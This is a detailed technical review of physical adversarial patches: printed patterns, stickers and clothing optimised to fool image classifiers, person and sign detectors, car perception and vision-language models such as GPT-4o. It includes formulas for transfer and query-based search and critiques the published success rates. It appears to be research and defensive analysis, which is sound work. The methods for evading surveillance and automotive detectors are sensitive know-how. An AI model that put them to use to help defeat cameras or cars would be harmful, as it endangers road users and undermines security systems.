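Suppose that an attacker wants a classifier to give an object the label y\*. With a digital file x′, the attacker maximises log P(y\* | x′). In front of a camera, the model receives t(x′) instead, where t stands for one particular combination of print, light, distance and angle. The attacker cannot know which t will occur, but can describe the likely ones as a probability distribution T and maximise the average over it:

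E[log P(y\* | t(x′))], with t drawn from T

This is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Computing the exact average is impractical, so the attacker draws n conditions at random and uses

(1/n) · Σ log P(y\* | tᵢ(x′))

The updates then run as in the basic loop, with a fresh sample each time. For a 3D object, t includes rendering the object. In a simple renderer, every screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b is the background. The gradient passes back through M. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at each step and, because computing a new pose was slow, reused up to 32 of them in the next step. They also subtracted a penalty for the average visible difference between the altered and original objects.

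A pattern of two neighbouring pixels is enough to show what averaging changes. Let a detector's raw score for "person" be

s = 2.5 − 5p₁ + p₂

Close up, the camera separates the two pixels. Far away, it blurs them, so both take the value (p₁ + p₂)/2 and the score becomes 2.5 − 2p₁ − 2p₂. The logistic function turns these scores into confidences:

| Pattern (p₁, p₂) | Close up | Far away | Average |
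|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), all black | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0), best close up | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| (1, 1), best on average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the pattern that works best close up fails to hide the person at a distance, while the other pattern works in both views. Darkening the second pixel lowers the score close up but raises it at a distance. With equal numbers of close and distant views, the average score is 2.5 − 3.5p₁ − 0.5p₂, so the optimiser brightens both pixels. If more than two thirds of the sampled views are close-ups, the optimiser returns to the pattern that works best close up.

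The choice of T therefore matters as much as the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and they offer no guarantee for conditions outside that range. Even within it, a pattern that works well on average can still fail in some views.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

The two penalties in the loss of Thys and colleagues both come from the 2016 work on spectacle frames, and many other attackers use them. The printable-colour penalty, or non-printability score, starts from a list C of colours that the printer can reproduce. In the version that Thys and colleagues used, each pixel p of the pattern adds its distance to the nearest printable colour:

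L_nps = Σₚ min over c in C of |p − c|

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) instead multiply each colour's distances to all the printable colours, then add up these products over the colours in the pattern. If a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.6 adds 0.1 under the first formula and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015 under the second. A pixel at 0.5 adds nothing under either.

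This penalty steers the pattern towards safe colours but does not predict how they will look on camera, so some researchers measure how the colours change. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a colour chart on a shirt, photographed it, and fitted a quadratic formula to 960 pairs of digital and filmed colours. They applied this formula to the pattern during optimisation. Such a formula is specific to one printer, fabric and camera. Athalye and colleagues, whose prints varied, instead added random colour errors to T.

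The smoothness penalty is the total variation, which compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

In the two-pixel example, the pattern (1, 0) would cost 1 and (1, 1) nothing, so the penalty also favours the pattern that survives blur. It has a price, which Xu and colleagues measured in the supplement to their paper by varying the penalty's weight. These are the success rates of the resulting patterns against the detector YOLOv2:

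| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Digital | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 69% | 55% |

The pattern that did best on the computer did worst on film.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared these techniques in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Averaging over viewing conditions widened the range of views in which a patch worked, while the two penalties mainly affected how printable and smooth it was. The reconstructions did not simulate printing, so the comparison could not show any benefit from printable colours.

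### Rigid objects: a turtle and a stop sign

Athalye and colleagues first tested ten simulated 3D models. For each model, they picked 20 wrong labels at random and optimised a texture for each label. Over 100 random poses per texture, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 83.4% of the time on average. They then printed two objects, a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and walked around them taking 100 photographs of each.

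| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints every time, so the experiment was strong evidence that a physical object could fool a classifier from many sides. However, it tested only two objects and one classifier, Inception-v3, whose gradients the researchers had used. The simulated camera distance also varied by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units.

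Road signs are harder because a car's camera approaches them from far away. Eykholt and colleagues doubted that synthetic changes would capture every physical effect, so they also averaged over real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. They first optimised changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then confined the pattern to stickers in those places, shaped to look like graffiti or street art.

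The researchers trained the target classifier to recognise 17 kinds of American road sign. The art stickers made it label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked from 10 of the 15 positions, and four of the five failures were at 5 feet, the closest distance. The researchers also filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame, and the art stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8% of them. On a second classifier of their own, similar stickers worked from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

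In all these tests, the researchers cropped each picture around the sign by hand. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the attack produced the chosen label at an average rate of 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A classifier that receives a crop also doesn't have to locate the sign, an objection that *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised within months. Eykholt and colleagues had limited their claim to classifiers, and they later adapted the method to attack a detector.

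### From a board to a T-shirt

People vary far more than stop signs do. Thys and colleagues printed a patch, about 40 centimetres square, for a person to hold in front of the body. During optimisation they rotated it by up to 20 degrees and randomly changed its size, brightness, contrast and noise. When they added the patch to images digitally, it cut the detector's recall to about a quarter. They report that the printed patch generally worked if the person held it in the right position, but they published a video and some still frames rather than a success rate.

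A board stays flat, but a shirt does not. To model the folds, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame and matched them between frames. From each pair of frames, the researchers computed a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that carries every corner from its old position to its new one. A point at (φ, ψ) moves by

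Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the point's distance from corner i. There is one such formula for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. The first three terms shift and stretch the whole pattern evenly, and the sum adds local bending around the corners. During optimisation, the researchers applied these warps to the pattern before pasting it onto the wearer.

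The finished shirt was filmed in 24 new videos (928 frames), in which two or three people walked about and one of them wore it. It was tested against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which first selects promising regions of the image and then labels them.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
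| Xu and colleagues, without the fold model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the fold model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the folds made the shirt much more effective, but it still fooled YOLOv2 in only 64% of filmed frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It worked well up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 metres away. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not clearly capture the pattern. In a separate test at 1 to 2 metres, the success rate was 63% while the wearer ran in place and 32% while the wearer sat.

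The detectors ran at a confidence threshold of 0.7, which favours the attacker, although they still found over 97% of people in ordinary clothes.

### Clothes that work from all sides

A patch on the chest does little when the camera is behind the wearer. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues tried to make a fabric from which any piece would work as a patch. They trained a network to generate such patterns at any size. They then optimised a small unit of the network's input that repeats like a wallpaper design, with matching opposite edges, so that pieces cut across a join would work too.

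A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed fabric. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path, giving 192 frames for each garment. Averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the success rate against YOLOv2 was 89.3% for the dress, 77.1% for the T-shirt and 28.7% for the skirt, compared with 9.2% for a random texture. Having more fabric in view evidently helps, and the garments worked less well from the side, where the camera captured less of the pattern.

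The earlier designs had little effect overall in the same test, in which the wearer turned through a full circle. YOLOv2's average precision was 99.5% with the patch of Thys and colleagues on the clothing and 100% with the pattern of Xu and colleagues, compared with 35.9% with the new fabric. The comparison is a little unfair to the older patterns, which were designed for a person facing the camera.

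In 2023, Hu, Chu and colleagues dressed virtual people in virtual clothes and optimised the texture through a differentiable renderer (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*). (Other researchers do this for cars, which are easier because they do not fold.) They limited the texture to patches of a few colours, so that it resembled ordinary camouflage, and deformed the virtual clothes at random. Warping a flat sewing pattern directly would push colours off the edge of one piece and onto the wrong part of the body, so they built a second flat map, on which pieces that meet at a seam lie side by side, and warped the pattern there.

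Three actors wore the printed clothes and turned around 3 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, again for 192 frames per outfit. Against Faster R-CNN, the clothes succeeded in 85.94% of frames, compared with 99.36% in the digital test. Clothes optimised without the random deformations succeeded in only 19.27%, and random camouflage never succeeded. The success rate stayed above 61.5% when the actors were within 4 metres.

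Hu, Chu and colleagues also cast doubt on the 2022 fabric. They agree with Cao and colleagues that the usual requirement, an overlap of 0.5 for a box to count as a detection, overstates an attack's success. When they lowered the requirement to 0.1 in a digital test, the 2022 texture's success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 99.98% to 21.73%, while the rate for their own texture barely changed, from 99.52% to 99.21%. The filmed results for the 2022 garments all used the 0.5 requirement, so they may be similarly inflated.

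### The gap between digital and filmed results

The two studies that report both digital and filmed success rates for a whole garment show a clear loss on film. The best shirt from Xu and colleagues kept about 77% of its digital success against either detector, and the clothes from Hu, Chu and colleagues kept about 86%. Both teams modelled folding cloth when making their patterns. The 19.27% for the clothes without random deformations better indicates what happens when a digital test leaves out something that matters.

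Yuan and Zhang made the most detailed comparison. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 305 positions on average. For every photograph, they also made two simulated versions from the same camera position. One used the common shortcut of distorting a flat image of the patch and pasting it onto the picture. The other placed the patch inside a 3D reconstruction of the scene. This table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label:

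| Distance | Angle | Photographed | Flat image pasted on | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
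| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

Overall, the pasted patches succeeded in 51.7% of pictures and the real ones in 45.3%. These figures are similar only because large errors cancel out. Pasting badly overstates success in close views from the side and understates it in distant views. The 3D reconstruction is much more accurate at short range, but beyond 3 metres it overstates success by around 15 points or more. A single digital success rate is therefore a poor predictor of where a printed patch will work.

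In the photographs, steep angles did not always defeat a patch. The highest success rate in the table came from the steepest views at 1 to 3 metres. With only seven objects, the mix of objects in each band could explain part of this.

The filmed evidence is narrow in other ways. The turtle and the baseball were tested against one classifier, and the stickers against two that the attackers had built themselves. Xu and colleagues used an iPhone X for their main test. Hu, Chu and colleagues tested their clothes against one detector, in two places, on three actors of nearly the same height. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested four detectors, but for one of them, YOLOv3, they halved the size of the images first. In all six experiments, the attackers had full access to the model.

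### How serious the threat is

Thys and colleagues warned that an intruder could get past a surveillance camera by holding up a piece of cardboard. Later papers make similar claims about newer models. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear printed patches 24 centimetres square in view of a detection system, and report that it failed completely to find them. They ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, so one trial changes the success rate for that combination by 5 percentage points. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after printing and in real scenes.

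*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the early dispute over whether printed patterns were a real danger. Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed images could fool a classifier, and sceptics replied that the effect would not survive realistic changes of view. The turtle and the stop-sign stickers showed that it could, and the sceptics then questioned whether such attacks would work on detectors. It is now accepted that printed patterns can work, but there is still disagreement about how often they work outside the conditions their makers chose.

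Printed patterns consistently work less well from farther away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 kinds of printed patch, using 540 frames shot on an iPhone 16 Pro under five levels of light. As the camera moved back to 9 metres, the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85%. Many surveillance cameras are farther from people than the 2 to 4 metres at which the clothing experiments worked best.

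A second weakness is that a single failed frame can expose the wearer. Suppose that a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames and an alarm rings at the first detection. If the frames were independent, the wearer would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying hidden for ten frames. At the T-shirt's 57% success rate, the chance would be 0.4%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the wearer's real chance is higher, but the frames still vary because a person walking past a camera turns, bends and changes distance.

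In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks for hiding signs, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and type of sign, driving three times for each at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

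The car recognised the sign on every run in 28 of the 30 set-ups and missed it on every run in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker could not access. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported that its signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. Both results can be true, since success on one car is evidently a poor predictor of success on another.

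Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, and the car still reacted as if the sign were there. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, while an attacker faking a sign has to succeed only once. If a fake sign had an independent 10% chance of fooling the detector at each moment, it would have a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten moments. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% by the usual measures to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

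They suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but their results only partly support that. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were on a car that did remember them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software probably explain at least as much of the failure.

The average across cars also matters less to an attacker than to a regulator. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from one car model needs only one pattern that works on it. Wang and colleagues tried six patterns on that car's stop-sign recognition, and two worked in all three runs. Finding such a pattern would probably require a car of the same model to practise on.

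## Patterns against models whose details are unknown

Someone who wants to fool a commercial car or security camera usually has only black-box access, so they cannot compute the gradient used in the basic loop. They can instead develop the pattern on surrogate models and rely on it transferring to the target, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did with their four cars, or they can use query search, showing the target many trial patterns and using its output scores to improve them. Query search requires a lot of contact with the target beforehand, while transfer requires none, but it optimizes the pattern against the target itself rather than a surrogate.

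### Averaging over several surrogates

A pattern computed on one surrogate may exploit a quirk that no other model has. The usual remedy is to average the loss over M surrogates:

L(p) = (1/M) · Σ Lₘ(p)

Here Lₘ(p) is the loss of pattern p on surrogate m, averaged over photographs and viewing conditions. As with averaging over photographs, the optimization favors patterns that work across the whole set of surrogates. Such a pattern exploits something the surrogates have in common, which the target may share.

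In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a study of image classifiers, going from three surrogates to four raised the average success rate over eight targets from 40.6% to 45.2%. Success varied widely by target. The attack worked about 78% of the time against two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but only 30% and 34% of the time against two transformers, which relate every part of the image to every other part. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that the success rate keeps rising with the number of surrogates. With enough surrogates, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model of that year, though it spread its changes over the image instead of using a patch.

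With equal weights, one surrogate's loss can dominate the average. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers surrogate A's loss by 10 and raises surrogate B's by 2. The average loss falls, so the attack brightens the pixel. But if A's losses run on a scale ten times as large as B's, the change is twice as large for B after rescaling. Adaptive weights are meant to correct this. The attacker uses the loss Σ αₘLₘ(p) and adjusts the weights αₘ during the optimisation.

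There are two opposite ways to adjust them. A min-max scheme raises the weight of the surrogate with the highest loss, so that the pattern has to work on the most stubborn model. AdvAD, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, instead uses

αₘ ← αₘ − η · ∂L/∂αₘ

and then rescales the weights. The derivative is just Lₘ, so the surrogate with the highest loss loses the most weight. With losses of 4 and 1, equal starting weights and η = 0.05, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. This does keep a large loss from dominating. If the loss is large because the pattern is failing on that surrogate, however, the rule turns the optimisation away from the very model that needs work. In practice it hardly mattered: without the adaptive weights, the detectors' mAP was only 0.1 to 0.4 points higher.

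### The 2019 baseline

Wu and colleagues made the first systematic study of transfer between detectors. They computed patches on 10,000 photographs of people from COCO and tested them on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, called C4 and FPN. This is the average precision for "person" that each patch left:

| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN C4 | Faster R-CNN FPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
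| No patch | 63.6% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey patch | 48.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 28.3% | 31.5% |
| Faster R-CNN C4 | 37.9% | 57.6% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| Faster R-CNN FPN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| Three detectors together | 13.4% | 29.8% | 21.1% | 24.2% |

Transfer was highly asymmetrical. The YOLOv2 patch was more effective against both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches computed on those versions, while the C4 patch left YOLOv3 only 8 points below the grey control. Using several surrogates was not automatically better than using a single well-chosen one. The patch in the last row was computed on a group that included YOLOv3, yet it was less effective against YOLOv3 than the patch computed on YOLOv2 alone.

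Even models with the same design can respond differently to a patch if their weights differ. A patch computed on the original YOLOv3 lowered that model's average precision to 17.8%, but only to 36.1% on a version that Wu and colleagues retrained from scratch.

The patches also worked on two other photograph collections, Pascal VOC and INRIA, including on detectors trained on VOC instead of COCO. A patch computed to hide people lowered average precision for all 20 VOC classes, and always by more than a grey patch did, but the grey patch alone caused most of the drop for some classes. Average precision for buses was 82.9% with no patch, 26.9% with the grey patch and 13.5% with the computed one. For aeroplanes, the grey patch cut it from 77.5% to 3.0%, so the computed pattern could lower it by at most 3 more points. Average precision for horses was higher with a patch computed to hide horses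 (27.9%) than with the grey patch (22.7%).

The patterns transferred much less well once printed. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, which had not been used as a surrogate, was the easiest detector to fool with a printed poster but was quite robust to the shirts. Wu and colleagues also tested the YOLOv2 poster upside down, a stricter control than grey because it keeps the same colours and shapes. The upside-down poster performed poorly, so the pattern was exploiting something specific in what the detectors had learned.

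### Two newer transfer papers

AdvAD's results cover three detectors: YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, an older one-stage detector. The patch was computed on the first two, which leaves SSD as the only real test of transfer. The baselines are the methods of Thys and colleagues and of Hu, Kung and colleagues, a transfer method called T-SEA, and a patch credited to NAPGuard. These are SSD's mAP figures over all classes:

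| Patch | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| White | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| NAPGuard | 48.1% | 34.6% |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues | 45.7% | 33.3% |
| T-SEA | 40.1% | 32.8% |
| Thys and colleagues | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| AdvAD | 32.1% | 26.3% |

AdvAD transferred better than the other methods, but its lead over a loss from 2019 is only 5.4 points on one dataset and 2.5 on the other. The comparison on Faster R-CNN (29.3% mAP for AdvAD on COCO, 33.6% for the Thys method) is unfair because AdvAD had access to that detector's gradients, while the Thys patch was computed on YOLOv5. On VOC, the Thys patch lowered YOLOv5's mAP slightly further than AdvAD did, to 18.6% compared with 19.2%. Adding SSD to the surrogates lowered its mAP only from 32.1% to 30.7%, so a detector can be nearly as hard to fool when it is among the surrogates as when it is not. For the driving simulator and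 printed patches, the paper gives example pictures but no success rates.

Yan and colleagues tested patches for hiding pedestrians on eight detectors, including YOLOv2, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. They describe the attack as black-box, but when they compare it with five earlier methods, the figures for their own method come from testing each patch on the same detector it was computed on. In that comparison, their method gave the lowest mAP on all eight detectors, ranging from 0.9% on YOLOv2 to 28.4% on Faster R-CNN. On those two detectors, the Thys method gave 5.7% and 39.4%, and T-SEA gave 1.7% and 31.2%.

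The transfer results are in a separate grid, whose labels contradict the text about which axis shows the attacked detector. The text is more plausible, because under the labels a patch made for YOLOv2 would work better on YOLOv4 (0.08% mAP) than on YOLOv2 itself (0.89%). If the text is right, patches computed on the YOLO models left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 32% to 44% on INRIA, and patches computed on other detectors left YOLOv8 with 12% to 21%. That would be strong transfer, but the grid has no random-pattern control, and the patches were pasted onto photographs digitally.

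### Searching with the target's own scores

Query search replaces the gradient with an estimate. The attacker adds a small random change to the pattern, notes the target's score, subtracts the same change and notes the score again. The difference shows how steeply the score rises in that direction. Averaging over N random directions εᵢ, with step size σ, gives

g ≈ (1/N) · Σ [s(p + σεᵢ) − s(p − σεᵢ)] / (2σ) · εᵢ

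This is the method of natural evolution strategies, or NES. Take the three-pixel detector from the basic loop, whose score is 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 0.5, and suppose that the attacker does not know the formula. With σ = 0.1 and four trial directions that move each pixel up or down, the queries give:

| Direction | Score difference | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.30 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
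| (1, 1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.70 | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.50 | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |

The average of the last column is (2, −1, 0.5), which is the true gradient. Every slope mixes the effects of all three pixels. Multiplying the slope by the direction gives each pixel's own effect the same sign every time, while the other pixels' effects change sign and cancel in the average. Here they cancel exactly, because the four directions are balanced and the score is linear. With random directions and thousands of pixels, the estimate is noisy, and the attacker needs more queries to make it more accurate.

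*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also describes a simpler search, SimBA, which picks random directions from a fixed set and adds or subtracts each one. Neither method needs a gradient through the renderer, so both can be used with an ordinary game engine. Wang, Yao and colleagues searched in a similar way for sticker layouts on a 3D vehicle in *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024). An attacker can also get a score from a model that answers only in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), for example, the loss depends on similarity of meaning.

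*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, which combines NES with a search for the best patch position and size under a cap on queries. At each step, the attack chooses a promising position based on the results at earlier ones, then tries several random changes to the pixels there. The reward is the fall in the target's confidence in its original top label. If the reward stops improving, the patch grows. An attack counts as a success only if the confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower, measured on the plain image without averaging over viewing conditions.

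| Target | PatchBandit | Median patch area | Without the position model | Fixed patch, 14.8% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 89.6% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 61.3% | 55.4% |

Letting the patch grow clearly helped, since it produced more successes with smaller patches. The model for choosing positions did not clearly help, although MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that placement plays a key role. They report no random-pattern control either, which matters because a patch covering 8% of the image can hide a small object completely.

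The number of queries PatchBandit needs is unclear. One set of results gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and 177 for Faster R-CNN, while another gives 49 and 8 for the same success rates. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the lower figures when they compare PatchBandit with an earlier attack that took about 110,000 queries. They did not rerun that attack, and it produced one patch to use on all images, whereas PatchBandit starts a new search for each image. To fool a real camera this way, an attacker would have to query the detector with pictures of the scene beforehand. The test with printed patches was a pilot using bottles in four conditions. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair once and a television once, and twice labelled it correctly but drew the box in the wrong place.

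An attacker can also combine the two routes. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker computes a perturbation on 20 surrogates and uses the target's outputs only to adjust the weight given to each surrogate. The search therefore covers 20 numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and it needed about 3 queries on average to produce a chosen wrong label.

### Newer detectors and models that take text

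Patterns computed on older detectors mostly fail on recent ones. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published patterns made for YOLOv2, including those of Thys, Xu and both Hu teams, as clothing seen from raised cameras. YOLOv12n, a small detector from 2025, still found 93% to 98% of the people. The paper's own pattern, also computed on YOLOv2, cut recall to 64% on YOLOv8n and 67% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92% on YOLOv12n.

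These figures are hard to reconcile with the strong transfer to YOLOv8 that Yan and colleagues report. The gap probably arises partly because a flat patch pasted onto a photograph is an easier case than clothing seen from above, and partly because mAP can fall a long way while the detector still finds most people.

Huang and colleagues also tested Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. Patterns made using YOLO models succeeded against it in 16% to 62% of cases, and the pattern made using Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74%. They report that YOLO patterns succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases, but elsewhere they report 79% for their YOLOv2 pattern against the same detector. Because this discrepancy is unexplained, their success rates across detector families are best treated as rough.

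Patches made to fool classifiers reduce detectors' accuracy even less. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered mAP from 36.9% to 33.6% on Faster R-CNN and from 45.7% to 41.5% on YOLOv11.

Patches can, however, transfer to large models that take both images and text if the attacker picks suitable surrogates. Many of these models use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and public encoders can stand in for private ones. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) optimised patches so that several public encoders gave a driving scene nearly the same numbers as a target picture, such as a stop sign. They then asked commercial models about 992 patched scenes. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 40.3% of scenes, GPT-4.1 for 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 14.5%. Two earlier patch methods stayed below 2% on all three.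 Most of the improvement comes from matching the encoders' numbers, since an existing method that does so reached 34.3% on GPT-4o when confined to a patch. The patches were digital, and all three models have since been superseded.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used query search to make patches for three driving models, then tested each patch on the other models. In a simulator, the patches appeared on a bus shelter beside a crossing and on a motorway billboard. A patch kept 73% to 91% of its success when moved to another model, and models with similar image encoders shared weaknesses most. By contrast, patterns made for older detectors seldom work on vision-language models.

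### What a failed transfer test shows

Liang and colleagues show most clearly that a model can resist existing patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Their test set included 41 photographs of people in shirts whose patterns had been optimised against older detectors. The shirts had no visible effect on any of the eleven newer models, which located 95% to 100% of the wearers, so a test using only these shirts would have passed all eleven. Liang and colleagues then computed a new patch for each model and pasted it onto the same photographs. YOLO11s, YOLO26s and the vision-language model InternVL3-2B missed every person they had found when a grey square was pasted on instead, and PaliGemma 2-3B, another vision-language model, missed 97.6%. Pasted patches have an advantage over photographed shirts, but not one large enough to explain a rise in failures from almost none to 100%.

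YOLO-World and MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on only 2.5% of these photographs, even though the attacker had their weights. Unlike resistance to the shirts, this is evidence of robustness, but for MiniCPM-V 4.6 it depends on how the request is worded. Across all the test photographs, the patch for that model succeeded 9.2% of the time with the request used to compute it, which began with "Locate the person", and 42.7% of the time when the request began with "Identify the person" instead.

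A failed transfer test therefore shows only that one pattern, from one set of surrogates, did not work under one set of conditions. Before counting a failure, the tester should check that the pattern works on its own surrogate, because a badly made pattern fails everywhere. Testing more patterns reduces the uncertainty slowly. If 20 independently made patterns all fail, the true success rate of patterns made that way could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). This calculation doesn't cover patterns made with a different surrogate, which can perform very differently. In the 2019 study, YOLOv3's average precision was 57.6% when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN C4 and 18.1% when it was YOLOv2.

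Testers who own the model can do better because they can use its weights to attack it directly. Testers who don't own it, such as a game developer facing a cheat's hidden detector, can run a query search if they can get a copy of the model and read its scores.

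## Defending a vision model and checking that the defence holds

The owner of a vision model can run white-box attacks on it, and will usually find that some succeed. The owner can then retrain the model, clean each image before the model receives it, switch to a method with a mathematical guarantee, or compare the model's output with other evidence. Most of these defences appear to work against patterns made without knowledge of them, but many do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

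### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, assumes that an attacker has first altered every image in the worst way available:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and S the set of changes the defender expects. S might contain every change that moves no pixel by more than ε, or every possible patch of a certain size. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by running an attack such as projected gradient descent on each batch, then updates the weights on the altered images. With ten attack steps per batch, training needs about eleven times as many passes through the network, but the finished model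 runs at normal speed.

The protection beyond S is usually limited. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches on them. The success rate of one attack on stop signs fell from 72.8% to 19.0%. Patches on people worked about as well as before, and patches on cars still succeeded in 50% to 61% of images.

An attacker can also compute new patches on the retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeated this cycle several times with YOLOv10. Each round of training made the detector more robust, but against the next generation of patches its performance only partly recovered. (Cheat developers can retrain an aimbot's detector on a game's patterns in the same way.)

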